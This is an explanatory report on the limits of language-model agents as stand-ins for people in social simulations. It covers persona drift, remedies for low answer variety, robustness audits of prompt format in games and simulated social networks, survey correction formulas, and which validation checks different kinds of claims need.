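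Tuning probably also gives agents shared traits, such as the politeness of Smallville's inhabitants and the hyper-accuracy of Aher and colleagues' simulated participants. A persona prompt can change an agent's job and opinions without removing these traits. When such agents interact, their readiness to agree can make their opinions even more alike.

Wang and colleagues found less variety in the answers from all four of their models than in people's answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially uniform. When the team sorted each set of 100 answers into five categories, the answers usually fell into only three. But all four models had received further training after learning from text, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each stage contributed.

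### Invented details

A researcher who finds the agents too alike might ask a language model to write each one a fuller biography. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, found that this can make the results worse. They generated about a million personas with six models, using four levels of detail:

1. Age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data without a language model.
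2. The same facts, plus details such as income and occupation that a model chose from fixed lists.
3. Further details that the model wrote freely, such as political affiliation and leisure interests.
4. A free-form life story.

The team simulated the 2024 presidential election with 1,000 personas per state. When Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas and cast their votes, the personas based only on census data came closest to the real result. Each addition of model-written detail moved the simulated electorate to the left, until every state voted Democratic. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections drifted similarly, although the model's training text presumably included the results.

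The life stories were also too cheerful. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were common, while hardship was largely missing. Li and colleagues think this helps explain the political drift, but they did not test the link. The personas also increasingly preferred *La La Land* to *Transformers*, and liberal arts degrees to science and engineering, so they could mislead film studios and universities as well as political campaigns.

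The drift appeared in more than one model, but it is not inevitable. A Chinese model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right in a simulation of the 2020 election. If one model writes all the biographies, the agents are likely to share its outlook, even though the biographies make them look different.

### What the remedies leave in place

Researchers have tried to restore the missing variety at different points, from the choice of model to the final estimate.

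| Remedy | What it can improve | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Draw answers from probabilities | Minority views within a group | Errors in the probabilities |
| Use a base model | Narrowing and slant caused by tuning | Outsiders' descriptions, weaker role-playing |
| Add data about real individuals | Differences between members of a group | Shared habits, such as cooperating too much |
| Fine-tune on survey answers | Averages and spread on similar questions | Errors on new subjects |

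Drawing answers at random helps only if the probabilities are realistic. If a tuned model gives "yes" a probability of 99%, about 990 of 1,000 agents will still say yes. Raising a setting called temperature evens out the probabilities, but turning 99% into 60% requires a temperature of about 11, and the usual setting is 1. The same change would also turn 99% into 60% on questions where people are almost unanimous. High temperatures also produce nonsense in free text. GPT-4 became incoherent at 1.4, and its answers were still less varied than people's on three of Wang and colleagues' four measures.

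Asking the model to estimate the probability of each answer, as THESEUS did, avoids this problem. A model that would nearly always answer yes may still estimate that 60% of such people would say yes, though that estimate can be wrong.

Base models avoid the effects of tuning, and they scored better in Santurkar and colleagues' comparison, but some of that advantage may be illusory. The highest scores for every income and ideological group came from ada, a small base model that was also the only one of the nine that did not generally improve when told to answer as a member of a group. A model can score well on this measure by spreading its answers widely even if the question's meaning barely affects them, but such variety isn't useful because it doesn't reflect how people differ. Shor and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in which models' answers became close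 to uniformly random once the researchers shuffled the answer options.

Using data about real individuals avoids the problem with invented biographies, because the details come from the person. In Park and colleagues' study, such data made the spread of answers more realistic but did not reduce the excess of money-maximising choices. Peng and colleagues' simulated twins were also based on real individuals' data, and they were still too alike.

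Fine-tuning on survey answers adjusts the model's probabilities directly. One common method penalises the model according to how far its probabilities are from a group's real distribution of answers, so it learns to give an answer a probability of 60% where it used to give 99%. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model came closest to people's spread of answers. But Morris and colleagues point out that to fine-tune a model on questions about recent events, a researcher would have to run the survey that the simulation was supposed to replace.

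A researcher who can afford only a few human answers may do better to use most of them to correct the simulation's result than to use them all for fine-tuning. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) found that this gave a better balance between systematic and random error on a fixed budget. Suppose 58% of 10,000 agents support a policy. The researcher then asks 500 people, and 50% support it, compared with 56% of the agents modelled on them. The agents overstate support by 6 points, so the corrected estimate is 52%.

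This works even if the agents are poor copies of people, but it corrects only the estimate. The 10,000 agents are still as alike as before, and the correction will not make them argue like real neighbours in a simulated town meeting.

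## How can a simulation be checked before anyone relies on it?

A pollster can correct a simulated poll with a few hundred real answers. An official considering a new policy cannot do this because nobody has lived under it yet, even though that official has the most to gain from a simulation. Most of the available checks are therefore indirect. Researchers can rerun the simulation with small changes, compare it with simpler methods, test it on events whose outcomes they will later learn, and measure its errors on questions that people can already answer.

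### How researchers checked published simulations

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews how researchers have checked simulations of interacting agents. A database search in March 2025 found 209 papers. Following up references and discarding papers that did not simulate human social behaviour left 35.

The preprint *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* counts how many papers used each main method of checking a simulation, and some papers used more than one. Fourteen papers pointed to a resemblance to well-known social patterns, such as conformity. Twelve relied on the judgement of people or of a language model, and twelve on data from people. Only one relied mainly on the simulation's internal consistency. Researchers often judged the resemblance to social patterns by eye, which helps explain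 why most of the papers relied mainly on subjective evidence.

Even a comparison with human data can test the wrong behavior. Suppose a team builds a simulated social network to test a new feed algorithm, and shows that the agents' posts are worded like real ones. Unless the algorithm ranks posts by their wording, this is weak evidence about what the algorithm will do. The team would need to show that agents react to each other at realistic times and in realistic ways, because the algorithm responds to those reactions. Larooij and Törnberg found this mismatch between test and purpose even in the more rigorous studies.

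Larooij and Törnberg propose that a check should at minimum concern the outcome or mechanism that the simulation is meant to inform, use data from people, and cover several runs. Most of the 35 papers they reviewed reported a single run, and none varied its settings as thoroughly as they thought necessary. One person classified all the papers, so another reader might have sorted some differently, and the literature search is now 20 months old.

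Older agent-based models had similar problems. Other researchers' attempts to reproduce their results almost always failed, and some findings turned out to be caused by software bugs. Researchers could still trust a model if its builders fitted it carefully to data or kept it so simple, like Schelling's, that anyone could see why it behaved as it did. Larooij and Törnberg doubt that language-model agents suit either approach, because these agents are hard to fit to data and far too complicated to understand.

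### Can the problems be fixed?

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a more hopeful argument in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, which appeared in the same month as the preprint. They name five problems: too little variety, bias against particular groups, answers skewed towards pleasing the user, "alienness" (human-like answers from a process unlike human thought) and poor performance in new situations. They think all five can be addressed. Their suggestions include richer prompts, further training on social science data, and asking the model to predict people's answers as an expert instead of playing a role.

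Anthis and colleagues think researchers can already use simulations for exploration and for pilot studies, which might show, for example, that a survey question is ambiguous. A false lead does little harm in this kind of work, because researchers will catch it in a later study with people.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they mostly cover different simulations. The best results that Anthis and colleagues cite come from simulations in which each agent answers alone, such as those of 1,052 Americans and of the participants in 70 survey experiments. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed only simulations in which agents influence each other, so those results do not resolve their doubts.

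Anthis and colleagues also regard alienness and performance in new situations as the more fundamental problems, and expect progress on them to depend partly on better AI. Simulations of a new policy face the second problem because a new policy is a new situation. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* distinguishes mistakes in how researchers set up a simulation, which they can correct, from limits of the language model itself, which they can only work around.

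### One persona in three formats

A researcher can test whether a result depends on arbitrary choices without any human data. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, did this with a Prisoner's Dilemma that lasted ten rounds. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and earn these points:

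| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

Defecting always earns more in a single round, but two players who keep cooperating earn three times as much as two who keep defecting.

Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants as many points as possible. The researchers wrote it as a paragraph, a bullet list and a table. They ran each version 30 times, with two agents given the persona in the same format.

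With the paragraph, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time, but with the bullet list they cooperated 23.0% of the time. Depending on the format, a researcher might have reported that strategic agents learn to trust each other or that they don't.

These two figures come from the team's fuller study, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, October 2026). The study also varied the description of the game (for example, calling the choices "cooperate fairly" and "exploit") and the layout of the record of earlier rounds. The table gives the largest gap in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two versions.

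| Model | Persona format | Description of the game | Record of earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

Gemini's two smaller gaps and the gaps of 2.7 and 1.0 points in the last column could all be due to chance. The position paper had reported a persona gap of 76 points for GPT-5.2 and about 1 point for DeepSeek. A team that tested its prompts only on DeepSeek would have had little reason to worry about the format.

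Turning a paragraph into a list or a table changes some words as well as the layout, so a difference in emphasis may account for part of the effect. Knowing this would not help researchers much, since few would expect either change to matter. The way a program handles unreadable replies is even easier to overlook. In these games, the program counted them as defections, so a format that produced more of them would also seem to produce less cooperation.

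### How interaction magnifies a small difference

The agents also played against four simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random and one copied the agent's previous move. Switching GPT-5.2's persona from the paragraph to the bullet list changed cooperation by 27 points on average against these programs, compared with 75 when two agents played each other.

An invented example shows how this can happen. In it, two players each defect unprompted in 2% of rounds, and once either has defected, both defect for the rest of the game. Over ten rounds, they will cooperate about 82% of the time. If a new prompt raises the chance of an unprompted defection to 20%, they will cooperate only about 22% of the time, because an early defection ends cooperation for all the remaining rounds. Against an opponent who always cooperates, the same change would lower a player's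 cooperation only from 98% to 80%.

Interaction also magnified the format's effect for Claude and Gemini, but reduced it by about 9 points for DeepSeek. Ye and colleagues call the spread of a small difference through a simulation a "butterfly effect". So even thorough testing of a single agent can't replace testing the whole simulation.

### An echo chamber that depends on bullet points

The same team simulated a social network with 100 agents, each with a short biography and a fixed opinion on whether governments should regulate advanced AI. In each of 15 rounds, active agents read their neighbours' posts and could post, repost, reply or do nothing. The researchers scored how much agents favoured others who shared their view, from 0 if they mixed at random to 1 if they interacted only with agents who agreed with them.

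When the researchers rewrote the biographies from bullet points to prose, GPT-5.2's agents took the same type of action 99.7% of the time, but chose the same target for their reposts and replies only 55.1% of the time. They also chose agents from another camp more often, and by the last round the score was 0.194 lower. A check that counted only posts, reposts and replies would have missed the change.

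By comparison, Ye and colleagues had found in the position paper that connecting more like-minded agents at the start raised the score by 0.145, from 0.142 to 0.287. Researchers who study echo chambers want to examine causes like this one, but the format of the biographies affected the score at least as much.

The team's own audits also differ. In the position paper, doubling the number of posts in the feed strengthened the echo chamber for GPT-5.2, while making agents active more often had no clear effect. In the October study, the feed had no clear effect, but the level of activity did. The two papers used different statistical tests, which may explain some of the difference. Anyone who relied on the first audit would have concluded that the level of activity needed no further checking.

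### What an audit should vary

Ye and colleagues sort the choices behind a simulation into three levels.

| Level | What an auditor can vary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Language model, persona, memory, way of reasoning | Remember four rounds instead of two |
| Interaction | Who acts when, what they see and can do, how an intervention reaches them | Make agents active more often |
| System | Network, feed, rules, size and mix of the population | Give one camp the best-connected agents |

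An auditor can also change only how the program presents all of this to the model, for instance by reordering the instructions or renaming Agent A as Alice.

Some changes in a simulation's results narrow a claim without counting against the simulation. If an echo chamber forms only when like-minded people are connected from the start, the researcher can limit the claim to such networks. But if it forms only when the biographies have bullet points, the claim depends on a formatting choice that has no counterpart in society. Ye and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the claim first, decide which changes should matter to it, and write down in advance which results would mean it still holds.

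The claim to test about a policy is usually how much it changes an outcome, such as how much a fine for defecting changes cooperation. Ye and colleagues measured levels of cooperation, so their figures do not show how much a policy's estimated effect would vary when the simulation's setup changes. An auditor should rerun the simulation with and without the policy under each change.

A full audit soon requires too many runs to be practical. A simulation with twelve design choices and three reasonable options for each has 531,441 possible combinations. Changing one choice at a time leaves only 25 versions, but running each version 30 times on four models still takes 3,000 runs. It would also miss problems that appear only when two choices change together. Ye and colleagues suggest starting with the choices most closely connected to the claim and reporting which ones were left untested.

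A simulation can pass an audit and still be inaccurate. If its agents are so agreeable that they cooperate whatever the prompt, the result will stay the same when the prompt changes but will not match how people behave.

### The same facts in a different order

Even when simulated respondents never interact, their answers can also depend on how information about them is presented. In a January 2026 draft, Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the profiles of 200 Americans and asked for their views on 30 policies. They repeated this 100 times, changing only the order of the facts about each person.

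On 13 of the 30 policies, the highest and lowest estimates of support were more than 10 points apart. Support for cutting police spending ranged from 36% to 52%, so changing the order could turn majority opposition into majority support. Support for allowing abortion only in cases such as rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%.

These are the extremes of 100 attempts. The standard deviation was between 1 and 4 points, so most orders gave fairly similar results. Some of the variation may come from random sampling rather than the order. If 200 agents each have a 90% chance of giving one of two answers, sampling alone gives the share choosing that answer a standard deviation of about 2 points. An auditor should therefore repeat the same order many times and compare that spread with the spread across different orders. The model is also old, and newer ones may vary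 less.

Whether the draft's warning about rare groups holds depends on the measure. GPT-3.5 Turbo identified the majority's side on 80% of the policies for the whole sample, but on only 50% for the 121 Black Republicans, no better than chance. However, its average error in the level of support was slightly smaller for Black Republicans (27 points) than for White Republicans (29 points). The model represented Republicans in general poorly, so rarity cannot be the whole explanation. A check for subgroup errors should cover large groups as well as small ones.

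### Beating a simple rule

Like Park and colleagues, Shor and colleagues compare each model with a rule that always gives the most common answer. They then calculate the proportion of the rule's errors that the model avoids:

proportionate reduction in error = (rule's errors − model's errors) / rule's errors

Suppose 90% of people support background checks for gun buyers and a model predicts 92% of individual answers correctly. The rule of guessing the majority answer for everyone makes 10 errors per 100 people and the model makes 8, a reduction of 0.2. On a question that splits people 55 to 45, the rule makes 45 errors and a model that is right 73% of the time makes 27, a reduction of 0.4. The second result is less accurate but contains more information about who thinks what. Claude 3 Haiku, which did best in the draft's comparison of individual answers, got 72% right and avoided 35% of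 the rule's errors.

The right baseline depends on what the user would do without the simulation. It might be last month's figure for a poll, or people's guesses about the outcome for an experiment. Those guesses can be surprisingly good. Anthis and colleagues report that in the 2024 study of 70 survey experiments, GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual results after adjusting for measurement error, compared with 0.84 for ordinary people's predictions. They would have liked to know how GPT-4 did on the results that people failed to predict, where a simulation would be most useful.

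A conventional agent-based model with a few written rules is a good baseline for a policy simulator. If both give the same answer, officials can use the conventional model, because its assumptions fit on a page.

### Forecasts and familiar cases

Out-of-sample tests like Verasight's Senate forecasts were still rare in mid-2025, when Anthis and colleagues found only three studies that used data the model could not have seen.

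Anthis and colleagues also want researchers to register their predictions publicly, together with forecasts by human experts. Otherwise a team can run many simulations and publish only the one that succeeded. If 20 worthless simulations each have a 5% chance of looking impressive by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. *llms as behavioral study participants* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, warns that researchers can easily overinterpret noise in such work.

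Elections and surveys regularly produce new results to check a simulation against, but most policies do not. A city deciding whether to charge drivers for entering the centre cannot wait to see the effect of the charge, but it can first test the simulation on a past change. If it raised bus fares two years ago and has the passenger counts, it could set up the simulation without using those counts and see whether the simulated passengers respond to the fare increase as the real ones did.

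If the agents fail this test, the city has little reason to trust the simulation about drivers. If they pass, the city has evidence that they respond realistically to prices, but not that they would respond realistically to a campaign against the charge or to neighbours who refuse to pay. The emergency team at the American university faced the same limitation, because a simulation of a frightened crowd cannot be tested against an ordinary departure from a stadium. A test on a familiar case is useful only to the extent that the case depends on the same behaviour as the unfamiliar one.

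Matching a single total is weak evidence, so modellers have long required a model to reproduce several patterns at once. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* traces this approach to earlier agent-based modelling. The city could check how many passengers stopped taking the bus, at what times of day, in which districts, and whether they came back. It should also keep at least one past case in reserve, because the developers can't test the simulation on cases they have already adjusted it to fit.

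When no past case resembles the whole policy, researchers can sometimes test its parts. A study with a few hundred drivers could measure how they say they would respond to the charge, and another could measure how much hearing other drivers' plans influences them. Anthis and colleagues suggest this approach for policies too large for an experiment. It doesn't test whether the parts combine as the simulation assumes, and errors in simulated social experiments seemed to build up when the parts were combined.

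### Correcting the result with real answers

The simplest way to correct a simulation with real answers, described earlier, is to subtract the agents' whole error from the simulated result. A more general formula lets the researcher decide how much weight to give the agents:

corrected estimate = *H* + λ(*S* − *s*)

*H* is the average answer of the people interviewed, *s* is the average answer of the agents modelled on those people, and *S* is the average answer of all the agents. The weight λ usually lies between 0, which leaves the agents out, and 1, which applies the full correction.

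Suppose a council interviews 400 randomly chosen residents, and 47% of them support closing a street to cars. Support is 61% among the 400 agents modelled on them and 64% among 10,000 agents representing the whole town. The agents clearly overstate support, but the 3-point gap between the two groups of agents suggests that the residents interviewed happen to be a little less favourable than the town as a whole. Applying the full correction gives an estimate of 47 + (64 − 61), or 50%, while giving it a weight of 0.2 produces 47.6%.

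Both estimates are unbiased if the interviews are a random sample and the same method produced all the agents. Their precision depends on how strongly each agent's answer correlates with the answer of the person it simulates. The table gives the standard error in percentage points for two levels of that correlation.

| Correlation between agents and their people | Interviews alone | Full correction (λ = 1) | Best weight |
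|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 (λ about 0.2) |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 (λ about 0.7) |

At a correlation of 0.2, roughly what Peng and colleagues found for digital twins on new questions, applying the full correction gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the agents. Even with the best weight, the 10,000 agents add about as much precision as 16 extra interviews. At a correlation of 0.7, they add about as much as 350. Individual accuracy matters even to a pollster who wants only the total, because it determines how many interviews the simulation can replace.

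The formula also works for the effect of a leaflet if the researcher runs the same small experiment with people and with agents. But it can correct an estimate only by comparing it with what people have answered or done. The council could correct its estimate of support for closing the street, but not its estimate of how traffic would change afterwards. To correct an estimate for one group, such as shopkeepers, the researcher needs interviews with people from that group.

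If the simulated agents interact, the real sample would have to consist of whole groups, because residents who have discussed the closure with each other are no longer independent observations.

### Which checks does a claim need?

Ye and colleagues argue that stronger claims need stronger audits, and they distinguish exploratory uses, claims about mechanisms and policy advice. The table applies these distinctions to a simulated platform whose feed sorts posts by time instead of popularity, and adds the checks that use human data.

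| Claim | Example | Checks before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | "A feed in order of time might give partisan users more influence" | Several runs, at least one other prompt and one other model |
| Mechanism | "Partisan users gain because popular moderate posts lose their advantage" | An audit at all three levels, runs without the supposed cause, a match with several patterns in human data |
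| Policy recommendation | "Platforms should not adopt this feed" | All of the above, plus forecasts of similar changes, a comparison with a simple baseline, and human data on the effect itself |

A hypothesis needs only light checks because it is used to decide what to study next. But the next researcher would waste time following up a result that disappears with a different prompt.

The most informative test of a proposed mechanism is to remove the supposed cause and run the simulation again. If partisan users are said to gain because moderate posts began with an advantage, the test is to run the simulation without that advantage. If partisan users gain just as much, the explanation is wrong, however well the simulation matches real data. Passing this test shows how the simulated platform works, but the researcher still needs evidence that the real one works the same way.

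Some scientists would use these simulations only to generate hypotheses. They argue that agents aren't human, so rerunning a simulation can't provide evidence about people, however often it is done. Ye and colleagues take this objection seriously, but note that researchers already use such simulations to compare policies on public health and online platforms. They think a result that holds across several models when the simulation is changed in many ways deserves more weight than one that doesn't, though less than a study with people.

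A policy recommendation needs human data on the policy's effect, and an untried policy has none. An official can instead use the simulation as a source of hypotheses and start with a small, easily reversed trial. For example, a city considering a charge for driving in its centre could try it on a few streets for three months and publish the simulation's forecast before the trial begins. The trial would then test both the charge and the simulation. If the forecast was badly wrong, the city would know not to use the same simulation to set the charge for the rest of the centre.
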